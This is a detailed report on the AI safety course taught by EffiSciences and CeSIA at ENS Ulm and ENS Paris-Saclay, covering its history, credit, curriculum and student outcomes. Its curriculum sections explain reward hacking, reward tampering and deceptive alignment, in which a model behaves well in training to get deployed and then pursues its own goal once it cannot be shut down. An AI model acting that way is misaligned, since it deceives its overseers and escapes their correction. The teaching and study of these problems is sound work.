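# The AI safety course taught by EffiSciences and CeSIA at the École normale supérieure

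## What is the course, where and when was it taught, and does it count for credit?

The AI safety course at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris is a short course on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and technical research to reduce them. EffiSciences, a French non-profit, created the course, and its staff and volunteers began teaching it in the 2022–23 academic year. CeSIA, an organisation that grew out of EffiSciences, took over in 2024. The same group taught the same curriculum at a second school, ENS Paris-Saclay, where it is called the Turing Seminar. Nearly all the public information about the course comes from the organisers' progress reports, funding applications and personal web pages. The main exception is an official catalogue entry at Paris-Saclay.

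### The schools and the organisers

An école normale supérieure is a selective French state school that prepares students for research and teaching. ENS Ulm, on the rue d'Ulm in Paris, belongs to Université PSL. According to ENS (2025), its mathematics programme takes about fifty students a year, who also earn national bachelor's and master's degrees through partner universities, including Paris-Saclay. ENS Paris-Saclay is a separate school south of Paris, with about 1,300 students on its own four-year course and nearly 400 more in master's programmes.

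The Turing Seminar belongs to one of those master's programmes, Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage (MVA; "apprentissage" here means machine learning). The mathematics department of ENS Paris-Saclay has run MVA since 1996, now with several partner institutions. Students take it as the second year of a master's degree, and it has 180 places for the year beginning in September 2026, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning*. Classes meet on several sites, and Université Paris Cité's *Master in Mathematics and Data Science Mathematics, Vision, Learning (MVA)* lists ENS Ulm among them. A class at ENS Ulm may therefore be an MVA class, which probably helps explain why accounts of the AI safety course often group the two schools together.

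EffiSciences started in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century. When Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reviewed its first year of AI safety work in a mid-2023 post, it had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees, and it also worked on biological risks and climate change. The AI unit ran hackathons, talks and a ten-day bootcamp called ML4Good alongside the course. Its organisers wanted to teach inside universities to help AI safety gain the academic standing that, they argued, AI ethics already had in France. Young researchers would then no longer have to choose between AI safety and an academic career. The organisers suggested that anyone with a capable teacher might find it worth sending a couple of emails to ask about running a course.

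CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA or French Center for AI Safety, was founded in March 2024. In its public announcement late that year, CeSIA reported eight employees and three freelancers, and said it worked on policy, technical research, public outreach and teaching. It listed the ENS courses and ML4Good among its own activities, although both had begun under EffiSciences.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie provides much of the continuity between the two organisations. He wrote the curriculum while heading the AI work at EffiSciences, then co-founded CeSIA and became its executive director. He had done research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at the brain-imaging centre Neurospin, and had been a teaching assistant at MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp in Berkeley. He lists the MVA course among his teaching on his own site, but for ENS Ulm he lists only a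 one-day event, which was separate from the course.

Jeanne Salle writes that she discovered AI safety during her master's degree, volunteered at CeSIA, and "organized and taught the AI safety course in ENS Ulm". She is now a first-year doctoral student in AI safety in Tübingen, Germany. The course therefore depended, for at least part of the time it ran, on a teacher who was just starting her career.

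### From 2022–23 to 2026–27

The first year, 2022–23, is well documented. A class took place at ENS Paris-Saclay in March 2023, and by the summer Dana and colleagues reported three accredited courses with 40 students in total, or about thirteen per course. They placed the courses in "France's top 3 universities" and listed the MVA master's, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. That list covers only two schools, because ENS Paris-Saclay hosts MVA. Later in the same post, they describe ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm as two of France's top four research universities. Most likely, MVA students had one class and other ENS Paris-Saclay students had another. CeSIA's announcement of late 2024 mentions only ENS Ulm and MVA in its summary, so the extra class at Paris-Saclay had by then either ended or merged with the MVA one.

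Dana and colleagues also wrote that two of the 40 students would teach the course the following year, without naming them.

The evidence for 2023–24 is also good, though the dates have to be inferred. In spring 2024, Segerie, Salle and a third writer, Markov Grey, sought money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, to turn the course notes into a textbook. They said that Segerie had by then taught the Turing Seminar three times at the two schools, and that Salle had taught it at ENS Ulm. The application doesn't break down Segerie's three classes by year or school, so it is unclear whether they include any from 2023–24. They would all be from 2022–23 if he taught all three of that year's classes himself, but could come from both years if colleagues taught some of them.

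EffiSciences' *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* reports 28 projects from 44 participants at the end of the seminar, which it locates at both ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. The hackathon most probably took place in 2023–24. The hosts still called themselves EffiSciences, and a reader's comment on the post refers to GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, which came out in autumn 2023.

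The evidence for the 2024–25 course also comes from its organisers. CeSIA's late-2024 announcement describes the courses in the present tense, as something it was then offering at both schools. CeSIA's list of programmes that have used its teaching materials, *AI Safety Courses*, also has two completed entries for "ENS Ulm & ENS Paris-Saclay". Neither is dated, but the list seems to run from newest to oldest, since it ends with the first ML4Good bootcamp. One ENS entry is just below a programme from summer 2024, which would make it the 2023–24 course. The other is several places higher, which fits 2024–25. Both entries link the course to the MVA master's, so they are stronger evidence for a course at Paris-Saclay than for a separate class at ENS Ulm.

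There is no direct evidence that the course ran at either school in 2025–26. Segerie writes on his site, "I teach at the MVA Master's program", and he has edited the site fairly recently, since it also describes his later campaign for international limits on AI. But the teaching section looks old. It credits ML4Good with six runs in three countries, when CeSIA was already reporting about a dozen in late 2024. The present tense is therefore weak evidence that he still teaches there. CeSIA doesn't list an ENS course among its current programmes, but that list is undated, and a course that runs only in the autumn would be missing from it for most of the year.

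Université Paris-Saclay's official 2026–27 listing for the *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*, which covers students who applied between May and June 2026, includes the Turing Seminar among the first-semester modules. This shows that the programme intended to offer the course, but not that the course ran, how many students chose it or who taught it. There is no comparable evidence for the ENS Ulm course that year, and with Salle in Tübingen it is unclear who would teach it.

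Enrolment is less certain than the dates. According to the Manifund application, 100 machine-learning master's students enrolled "last year", and Grey later commented on the same page that "ENS Ulm + Saclay" had 100 students a year. That would be rapid growth from the 40 in 2022–23. However, "last year", written in spring 2024, could mean the academic year 2023–24 or the calendar year 2023, which would include classes from two academic years. The two counts may also measure different things, since the 40 attended and the 100 enrolled. The hackathon had 44 participants, under half of the larger figure, but EffiSciences does not say whether taking part was compulsory. The figure of 100 is probably the organisers' round estimate for both schools together. If nearly all of the 100 students came from MVA, they would make up more than half of a class of 180.

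EffiSciences and CeSIA also ran activities at ENS Ulm that are easy to mistake for the course. Dana and colleagues describe "training days", which condensed the Turing Seminar into a single day with less technical detail. Three of these had drawn 45 students by mid-2023, separate from the 40 on the accredited courses. Segerie gave one such day of lectures at ENS Ulm, and the recordings are on YouTube, where CeSIA also says it has published "our course". From spring 2023 there were also weekly Friday meetings at the school, with a talk, a discussion and time to work together. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about fifteen. The organisers don't describe either the training days or the Friday meetings as counting towards a degree.

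### Two versions of one curriculum

The organisers use the name "Turing Seminar" loosely. They used it for the teaching at both schools in 2023 and in the Manifund application. A photograph caption in CeSIA's announcement describes it as "our course in ENS Paris-Saclay". Segerie's site lists it as part of MVA, with the subtitle "An introduction to AGI Safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. The official French title doesn't mention AGI and translates as "Turing Seminar: safety and interpretability of general-purpose AI". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model.

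The two versions share a curriculum, and where they differ it is mostly in setting and in how much outsiders can verify.

| | ENS Ulm course | Turing Seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Host | ENS Ulm, Paris | ENS Paris-Saclay, through MVA |
| Audience | Students at ENS Ulm; department and year of study unknown | MVA master's students |
| Teachers | Salle; Segerie, according to the Manifund application | Segerie |
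| Official title | Unknown | *Séminaire Turing - Sûreté et interprétabilité des IA à usage général* |
| Enrolment | No separate figure | No separate figure; about 100 a year with ENS Ulm |
| Credit | Accredited, according to the organisers; value unknown | 2.5 ECTS in the catalogue for 2026–27 |

### Does it count towards a degree?

European universities measure coursework in European Credit Transfer System (ECTS) credits, with 60 credits for a full year of study. The organisers call their course "accredited", meaning that students earn credit for it towards a degree. In English, the word can also imply approval by an outside body, but their accounts contain no evidence of that.

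The Turing Seminar does count for credit. Université Paris-Saclay gives it 2.5 ECTS for twelve hours of lectures in French, with marks based at least partly on work during the term. That is half the usual credit, as nearly all the other modules in the programme are worth 5 ECTS. The few exceptions include a ten-hour course on responsible machine learning, also worth 2.5. In a leaflet for the 2022 intake, Université Paris-Saclay required MVA students to take eight taught modules from a choice of 48. Eight modules at 5 credits each, plus a research internship worth 20, add up to 60 credits, so the Turing Seminar makes up one twenty-fourth of the year. The catalogue also marks it "Module Opening", presumably an awkward translation of *module d'ouverture*, the usual French term for a course that broadens a programme beyond its core.

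That entry is for 2026–27, and the module may have had a different value in earlier years. MVA students could also earn credit for AI safety work in the responsible machine learning course, where Segerie helped to assess student projects on the subject.

The evidence that the course is accredited at ENS Ulm comes from its organisers. Dana and colleagues called it accredited in 2023, and the Manifund application and CeSIA's announcement repeated this in 2024. A CeSIA event page from the same year also mentions accredited courses "in top institutions like ENS Ulm". These statements add little to each other because they come from one small group of people. None gives a number of credits or names the department that awards them. No ENS Ulm catalogue entry for the course has turned up, though the school's full catalogue may well contain one.

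Credit for the course might count towards ENS Ulm's own diploma, or towards one of the national degrees that its mathematics students take through partner universities. Some students at ENS Ulm may also have been taking the MVA module, since MVA holds classes there. The organisers have been consistent enough over two years that their basic claim about credit is probably true, but it is unclear whether ENS Ulm has, or had, a credit-bearing course of its own.

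### The claim to be first

The organisers have long presented the course as a pioneer, and have extended the claim beyond France over time. In mid-2023, Dana and colleagues wrote that nobody else in France had taught academic courses on these risks. In late 2024, CeSIA called its courses "the only and first accredited AI Safety courses in France" and added a footnote, "and in the European Union?" Later in the same announcement, it limited the claim to the safety of general-purpose AI but extended it to "the first one in continental Europe since 2022?" By February 2026, a speaker biography in ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), the notice for a talk by Segerie in Paris, described the ENS course without a question mark as the first university-accredited course in the EU on the safety of general-purpose AI.

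Nothing published between CeSIA's 2024 question and the 2026 claim explains why the claim is more confident. The question was also about the EU, while the claim is about continental Europe, which includes Switzerland and Norway, both outside the EU, and excludes Ireland, an EU member. Even a firm answer to the question would therefore not quite have settled the claim.

The word "accredited" excludes from the claim the reading groups that student societies run without credit, and "general-purpose AI" excludes older teaching on AI ethics. Without the second qualifier, the claim might be false even within MVA, where the responsible machine learning module covers fairness, accountability, transparency and human control. Whether those topics count as AI safety depends on how the term is defined, and the organisers define it by the risks of the most capable general systems.

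To test the EU claim, someone would have to search EU university catalogues for a credit-bearing course on the same subject in 2022–23 or earlier. The closest thing the organisers have described is a worldwide survey of AI safety courses, made for their textbook application to show demand for the book. The examples they printed were Cambridge, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT, none of which are in the EU. The claim to be first in France is plausible, and the organisers were well placed to know of a rival course. The claim to be first in the EU may also be true, but so far it is only an assertion, and CeSIA itself once phrased it as a question.

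## What did students learn, and how was it taught?

In 2022–23 the course consisted of ten two-hour sessions. Dana and colleagues put the number of slides at about 1,001, all by Segerie, or roughly a hundred per session. The number may be partly a joke, but the sessions were evidently dense. They began with a summary of what the best AI systems could do, moved on to threat models (accounts of how AI could come to cause serious harm) and ended with interpretability, covering both vision models, which process images, and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *AI Safety 101*, a series of draft textbook chapters by Salle and Segerie, describes the same ten-session format at ENS Ulm, where the two taught master's students.

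The organisers came to think that even an academic course has to be very interactive. They advised other teachers, presumably from their own practice, to include a ten-minute discussion between students in some sessions and to set exercises at the end of each part of a lesson. CeSIA's lecture recordings on YouTube are in French, while much of the published reading is in English.

The course later became shorter. For a run that was probably in 2024–25, CeSIA lists seven two-hour sessions plus a project, which makes fourteen hours of class, down from twenty. The 2026–27 catalogue entry for the Turing Seminar lists twelve hours. The first cut may date from autumn 2023. EffiSciences held the hackathon that closed the seminar on 11 and 12 November, probably in 2023, when those dates fell on a weekend. A course that began with the university term and ended by then had room for about seven weekly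 sessions, but hardly for ten. The organisers don't say why they shortened the course or which topics got less time.

### A syllabus for readers

EffiSciences also adapted the March 2023 course into a seven-week reading syllabus. The weeks don't correspond to the course's ten sessions, and readers could skip interpretability, which the lectures covered at length. But the syllabus and the lectures overlapped a good deal. When Salle and Segerie began to write up what they had taught at ENS Ulm, they planned to cover topics including reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation, scalable oversight, interpretability and governance, all of which are in the syllabus.

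Week one covers how quickly AI is improving and what might follow if developers built AGI. EffiSciences' *An overview of AI risks*, written in July 2023, covers capabilities and then risks, in the same order as the lectures, and probably gives a fair idea of how they opened. One of its examples is a simple physics question about what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. In January 2022, some well-known AI scientists said that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to answer it, but ChatGPT answered it within the year. Another example is EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from two hours of play, faster than a typical person. The overview's list of what machine learning could not yet do, which includes long-term planning by language models, is now out of date.

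The overview sorts the risks by who would have to deal with them. Criminals or states may use AI to do harm. Developers who try to be careful may still lose control of a system, because the science of making AI pursue the intended goals is immature. AI may also disrupt the economy or other complex systems even when each developer prevents accidents locally. The overview labels the risks that concern future systems more than current ones, which is useful because opponents in the field often accuse each other of mixing the two.

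### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Weeks two and three cover the syllabus's central ideas. According to a literature review by Google DeepMind's safety team, which the overview cites, most accounts of how people might lose control of AI start with either the designers specifying the goal badly or the system learning a different goal from the one they specified.

Week two covers bad specification, usually called reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a system known as an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and training pushes that policy towards a high expected value of

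r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers can convey what they want to the agent only through these rewards. If the rewards only roughly match what the designers want, an agent that is good at maximising them will find ways to earn high rewards by doing things the designers don't want.

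The later textbook chapter on this topic, also part of *AI Safety 101*, links the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. It retells a possibly apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones. When they switched to total weight, it made large lumps of steel. The equivalent in AI is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, so it makes rubbish to throw away.

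The chapter distinguishes this behaviour, called reward hacking, from misspecification. A correctly specified reward can still be exploited because of a bug in the code. An agent may also interfere with the process that delivers the reward, which is called reward tampering. Proposed remedies include having the system imitate people, or training it on people's judgements of its answers, as developers do with chatbots. Neither fully escapes Goodhart's law, because a person's approval is also a measure, and a system can learn to win approval without deserving it.

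Week three covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the end. If the agent gets one point for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, the reward is correct, because the designers want the agent to collect the coin.

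An agent that has learned to get the coin scores one point on every training level. So does an agent that has learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin, because it bumps into the coin there. Training can only favour one policy over another when their rewards differ, and here they never do. Which policy the agent learns depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to represent. Running to the end may well be easier, since it doesn't require recognising a coin.

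The difference appears only when someone moves the coin, say to a ledge halfway along. The first agent stops to fetch it. The second runs past it to the end and scores nothing. It still jumps the gaps and avoids the enemies as well as before, but it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the end, because they assumed it would always pick up the coin there, the agent would behave the same way, but the fault would lie in the reward.

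| | Wrong reward | Wrongly generalised goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | The coin | The coin |
| What the reward pays for | Reaching the end | The coin |
| What the agent does | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Its score when the coin is elsewhere | Full | Zero |
| The obvious repair | Pay for the coin | Move the coin around during training |

Designers can therefore tell the two faults apart by checking the score while the agent is misbehaving. A high score suggests a fault in the reward, while a low one suggests a fault in what the agent learned. The distinction is rarely this clear in real systems. When a chatbot's reward comes from a second model that predicts human approval, that model may also go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and both faults can occur together. Varying the training works only if the designers think of the right thing to vary. In CoinRun, it is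 obvious afterwards that they should have moved the coin, but a general-purpose system will meet situations that nobody anticipated.

The overview treats deceptive alignment as a more serious case of the same fault. Under this hypothesis, a model with the wrong goal that understood its situation well enough would behave well during training so that its developers would deploy it. It would then pursue its own goal once they could no longer shut it down. Its good behaviour in training would therefore be no evidence about its goal, much as a full score on the training levels is no evidence that the CoinRun agent cares about coins.

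### Supervision, interpretability and governance

Weeks four and five cover possible solutions known as scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Week four covers one approach, breaking a task into pieces small enough to check. Someone with no time to read a long book could still check summaries of single pages, then check a chapter summary against those, and so on up to the whole book. The method depends on being able to split the task this way, and it is much less clear how anyone would divide up the task of having an original idea.

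Week five covers adversarial techniques, which set AI systems against each other or against deliberately difficult inputs. The best known is debate. As CeSIA's textbook describes it, two models argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This may help the judge pick the better answer even if they couldn't work it out alone.

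Debate doesn't require a task that splits up neatly, but it assumes that true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. A well-known objection is that a dishonest debater could give an argument so long and tangled that the honest one is sure it contains an error but cannot find it to show the judge. Adversarial training, also covered this week, means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training the model on them. It has a similar weakness, because it only helps if the search produces realistic versions of the situations that matter.

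In week six, readers choose between interpretability and agent foundations. Interpretability starts from the fact that developers can build and train a network without being able to say why it gave a particular answer, as Salle and Segerie explain in *Interpretability*, a later chapter of the textbook. Their earlier chapter on vision models introduces nine papers from 2017 to 2022. Some of the methods generate an image that strongly activates one part of the network, to show what that part responds to. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. The papers on "circuits" trace how simple detectors, such as those for curves, combine into detectors for whole objects. One of the nine, *Understanding RL Vision*, examines the inside of an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that students could already have encountered as a puzzle about goals.

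Agent foundations is more abstract. It uses mathematics and decision theory to study what it means for any system, including one that has to reason about itself, to have goals and act on them. Salle and Segerie didn't include it among the topics they named for their write-up of the ENS Ulm sessions, so it may have been mainly an option for readers.

Week seven, on governance, covers how a society could get developers to adopt safety measures through laws, technical standards or company commitments. Dana and colleagues do not mention governance in their short description of the lectures, but students must have come across it somewhere, because several chose it for their projects.

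### What came from AI Safety Fundamentals

The organisers credit AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), formerly AGI Safety Fundamentals, as an influence. Anyone could follow this curriculum online. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compiled it for people with varied backgrounds to read alone or in a discussion group. He did not intend it to teach programming or machine learning. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, ran the AISF course.

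EffiSciences took most of its topics and their order from AISF. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists the AISF weeks as of early 2023, and the first five match the subjects in the EffiSciences syllabus. Everyone on AISF then studied interpretability in week six, and week seven was governance by default, with agent foundations as the alternative. EffiSciences taught everyone governance and made interpretability the optional subject. This is a strange choice for a course whose lecturers gave so much time to interpretability, and they don't explain it. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* also ends with a unit on careers and projects, which the seven-week EffiSciences syllabus lacks.

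The course differed from AISF more in its lectures than in its reading list. By the estimates that Reynolds reproduces, an AISF participant read for 80 to 110 minutes a week, or just under eleven hours over the seven weeks, and then discussed the material with others. Students in Paris had twenty hours of lectures. Many were already training in machine learning, so the teachers could go further into the technical material, and they added many interpretability resources from outside AISF. Dana and colleagues argue that the seminar proved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps of a network's computation, was scientifically mature enough to teach. But giving the lectures shows only that there was enough material to fill them. Whether students could then use the methods is a better test, and the hackathon provides a little evidence on that.

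### Projects, a hackathon and other people's exams

Students had one weekend for their hackathon projects. EffiSciences' post about the event describes 27 of the 28 projects. By a rough count, only three of those contain new experiments or data, and most of the others are literature reviews or critiques. At least seven cover governance topics, such as the European Union's AI Act and whether companies should publish the workings of powerful models. One is a short story about a deceptive AI.

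The most technically ambitious project was by David Heurtel-Depeiges, who applied dictionary learning to a vision model. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Dictionary learning looks for a larger set of "features", patterns of activity across many neurons, so that a few features at a time are enough to reconstruct the network's activity. Researchers at Anthropic had published a prominent study of the method on a small language model just weeks earlier. Heurtel-Depeiges judged that 46 of 100 random features were interpretable and had a single meaning, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons.

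A gap of 46 to 2 is too large to be an accident of sampling. The weak point is that the result depends on someone looking at images and judging whether they have one thing in common. A reader's comment on the post shows how uncertain that judgment can be. The student had described one feature as responding to pointy objects with a metallic look. The reader thought it responded to closely packed rows of such objects, and predicted that it would respond to the sword throne from *Game of Thrones*. The reader also proposed a proper test, which was to give the description to another AI model along with random images, have it pick the ones that fit, and see whether the feature responds to the same ones.

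Segerie taught a large block of interpretability, although he publicly doubted how much it would help. He had written an essay criticising almost every argument for how interpretability would make AI safer. Two of his students, Gabriel Ben Zenou and Joachim Collin, wrote a document disputing his criticisms, and he replied in the comments on it.

The later format includes a project, but neither the organisers nor the university gives a full marking scheme, so it is not fully clear how students were graded. CeSIA offers certificates for programmes that use its textbook, which commonly require 80 per cent attendance, active discussion and a final project. These requirements vary by provider and do not show how ENS students earned credit.

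The organisers also put AI safety into courses that other people taught. In 2022–23 they and other researchers proposed a final exam on the subject in those researchers' courses, though they don't name the courses or say how many students sat it. A two-month remote hackathon with the Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris, also counted as an assignment in an AI course. The hackathon was about keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in training, which is the problem in the CoinRun example. These arrangements reached students who had never signed up for an AI safety course, and they took little teaching time.

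### What has changed since 2023

More recent courses show which parts of the syllabus have aged. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, still teaches reward misspecification and still separates it from the problem of what goal a system actually learns. But its opening week, once on general AI, now covers trends and timelines, including forecasts based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Teachers in 2026 have several years of measurements to use, whereas in 2023 they could open with one surprising answer from a chatbot.

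The evidence on learned goals has probably changed the most. Evidence for misalignment is now one of MAIA's main subjects, whereas the 2023 material relied heavily on toy games and hypotheses. At Harvard, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, applicants had to reproduce a paper on emergent misalignment before they could join. Researchers first reported this effect in 2025, when they trained a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and it also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Unlike in CoinRun, where the coin reward was correct, the training examples were themselves bad. But in both cases the system learned something broader than the examples required, or different from it, and students can now study this in a language model as homework.

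## What did the course do for its students?

The organisers carried out the only published evaluation of the course's effect on students, which covers its first year. In mid-2023, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported that 5 of the 40 students were looking to "upskill", meaning to build the skills for work in AI safety, and that 2 would teach the course the following year. The two groups may overlap, so between 5 and 7 students had taken or planned a further step.

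One of the classes took place in March 2023, and the organisers reported these results in about June. It was too early to know how many students would make a career of AI safety.

The organisers also counted results for most of their other activities that year.

| Activity, 2022–23 | People | Result reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited courses | 40 | 5 looking to upskill | 12.5% |
| ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
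| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | 4% |

The course looks weak compared with ML4Good, the ten-day bootcamp that the organisers called their best programme, but not compared with the hackathons and talks.

### The course and the bootcamp

The rates for the course and the bootcamp measure different things, because the 5 course students intended to do something while the 16 from ML4Good were already doing it. But the standard for the 16 was fairly loose. Dana and colleagues describe "highly engaged" people, apparently the same category, as convinced of the problem and working on it in some way. Their examples include policy jobs, research internships, writing blog posts and further study. By that standard, some of the 5 might have qualified within weeks, and the 2 future teachers would have qualified once they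 began to teach.

The two programmes also drew different people. ML4Good looked for motivated applicants who would give up ten days to work in a rented lodge in the countryside. It still looks for such applicants, and describes its bootcamps as support for people who want to work on reducing catastrophic AI risk (ML4Good, 2026). A master's student may choose a course out of the same interest, but also out of curiosity or because it fits the timetable.

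This matters a great deal if the organisers are right about who goes on to do useful work. They advised other groups to concentrate on a very small number of exceptionally bright or motivated people, who can be recognised in advance. A programme that selects such people will have good results almost regardless of what it teaches them. Nobody knows how many of the 36 bootcamp participants would have become highly involved that year anyway, but suppose it was 10. The bootcamp would then have made the difference for 6 people, or 17 per cent, which is not far above the course's rate before any similar deduction.

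The bootcamp was also much longer. Its technical sessions took about seven hours a day, at least at the start, with talks and reading in the evenings. At that rate, the ten days came to 70 hours, compared with 20 hours of lectures on the course. ML4Good participants had 3.5 times as much teaching, and the share who became involved was about 3.6 times as high. The close match is probably a coincidence, given how different the two outcomes are, but the course may have done worse partly because it was shorter.

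Some people may also have attended both the course and the ML4Good bootcamp. The organisers saw their one-day version of the course as a good filter for the bootcamp, and a keen student on the full course would have been an obvious candidate too. The organisers don't explain how they would divide the credit for someone who took the course, went to ML4Good and then became highly involved.

### Counterfactual full-time equivalents

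The organisers compared their activities using a measure they called the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one person does in a full-time job. "Counterfactual" means that the organisers tried to count only work that would not have happened without them. The measure was a forecast of the work people would do in the coming months.

For ML4Good the total was 7.4, or 3.7 for each of the two bootcamps. The organisers explained this as 3.7 new people starting full-time work on AI safety after each bootcamp, which is too literal. If the 7.4 comes from the 16 highly involved participants, each counts for a little under half a person on average. The score would be the same if all 16 worked about half-time entirely because of the bootcamp, or if all 16 worked full-time but about half of them would have done so anyway. The bootcamp would have changed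 what 16 people did in the first case and what about 8 did in the second.

The larger problem is how the organisers arrived at the numbers. They present them as their own estimates and mention neither a survey of participants nor a control group, such as rejected applicants. They had to judge what each person would have done without their programmes, and they published the results in a post that ended with an appeal for funds. They also counted some of their own work, since one entry in their table is for founding the AI safety unit and covers work that the founders would not otherwise have done.

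That probably explains a mismatch in the post. According to its summary, 30 students were turning their careers towards AI safety, but the total under this measure is 43 highly engaged people, equivalent to 23 working full-time. Founders and volunteers may well make up most of the other 13.

The organisers publicly admitted that they had spent too much on the hackathons, about €12,000, and that their study groups had failed. This makes their modest figures for the course more believable, but even an honest organiser would find it hard to judge what the students would have done without the course.

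The measure also leaves out some effects that a university course might be expected to have, including how much students learned. Dana and colleagues expected many of the students, especially those on the MVA master's, to become top AI researchers, but the measure would not count a student who joined an ordinary AI laboratory and was more careful there because of the course.

### Why so few went further

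The organisers concluded that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". They partly blamed a shortage of internships. Many of the best students wanted one in France but could not find any relevant to AI safety.

This is a serious obstacle for MVA students, because a research internship makes up a third of their year's credits. A student who finished the course enthusiastic about AI safety still had to find a placement within months, and a placement on another subject could easily lead to a doctorate on that subject.

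But the shortage can't explain much of the gap between the course and the bootcamp. Dana and colleagues say that the people they trained in general struggled to find a first internship in AI safety, and that presumably includes those from ML4Good. The shortage also doesn't readily explain why at least 33 of the 40 students were not counted as wanting to learn more, since they didn't need an internship to want that. It seems more likely that most of them took an interesting course and moved on, as students do with most courses, though some may have seen no point in studying further for jobs that did not exist in France.

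The organisers planned to offer internships and already had one research intern. They were also looking into starting a research laboratory in Paris. Opportunities in the city seem to have grown since then, though none of the evidence involves a known student of the course. In *AI evaluation*, a mathematician who finished a doctorate at ENS Ulm in 2025 describes a research post at Sorbonne University on checking how developers train the most advanced models. Vincent Corruble, who also advises CeSIA's textbook project, supervises the post. The mathematician's *Teaching* page lists an internship on the statistics of AI evaluation, supervised jointly with Corruble. According to its *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), CeSIA was hiring in spring 2026 for jobs in Paris or elsewhere in Europe.

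These are small numbers beside the course's enrolment. *CV Segerie 2026* (2026) puts CeSIA's team at seven people. If internships were the main obstacle, though, later classes should have done somewhat better than the first. The organisers could check this by asking former students.

### The case for keeping it

The organisers kept teaching the course despite their verdict. They argued that it had strong "instrumental value" because it improved their credibility and their relations with the universities, which would lead to more collaboration.

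Some collaboration did follow. In late 2024, CeSIA was helping to prepare an open online course with ENS Paris-Saclay. The university also listed the Turing Seminar for 2026–27, so the programme was willing to keep it four years after it began. This is better evidence of good relations than the organisers' own statements, although keeping one short optional module is a small commitment for a master's programme.

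The course has also been useful to the organisers outside universities. The second sentence of the short biography on the OECD's website, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, mentions his teaching at the École normale supérieure. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that advises on AI policy. It is hard to say how much this mention has helped him, since he has other credentials. CeSIA's policy work might have gone just as well without the course.

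The credibility argument is therefore plausible, but most of the benefit goes to the organisers. Students gain only if the credibility later leads to something they can use, such as a supervisor or a funded doctorate. The organisers hoped it would, as part of their wider aim of establishing AI safety in French universities.

The organisers also argued that the course proved mechanistic interpretability mature enough to teach, which is true at least in the sense that a university gave credit for it. They added that having interested students at such prestigious schools made a strong case for AI safety research in academia. This seems to conflict with their view that the course was poor at engaging people. Both could be true if students found the lectures interesting but did nothing about it afterwards. That is quite possible, but the organisers published no student ratings that would show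 it.

By late 2024, recruitment was again the main reason given publicly for the teaching. CeSIA wrote that courses, bootcamps and teaching materials could "attract and upskill top talents". It gave no new results for the course and did not mention the earlier verdict. It promised further articles on how it evaluated its projects quantitatively, but no such evaluation of the course has turned up.

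### Later careers

The best-documented career is that of a teacher, Jeanne Salle, who taught the ENS Ulm course with Segerie, probably in its first year. According to the Manifund application for the textbook, by spring 2024 she had a place on the Athena fellowship and was working on mechanistic interpretability. She then took part in MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and went on to a doctorate. ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which had no part in the course, lists her among its doctoral students on its *AI Safety and Alignment* page. She still teaches, as a facilitator on another AI safety course.

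This is the kind of career that the organisers hoped to encourage, but it is weak evidence of the course's effect. Nothing indicates that Salle took the course as a student, and she was already interested in AI safety when she began to teach it. Teaching master's students is good preparation for research and may have helped her applications, but she might have reached Tübingen without it. Even if she had taken the course, hers would be a single case, and one that came to notice because it went well.

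Segerie was an MVA student in 2020–21, before the course existed. Camille Berger may be one of the two students who were due to teach in the second year. In a comment on *AI Safety Atlas*, a later funding page on Manifund, Berger wrote about having co-led the Turing Seminar at "ENS Paris" while the textbook was being developed, but didn't mention having taken the course first.

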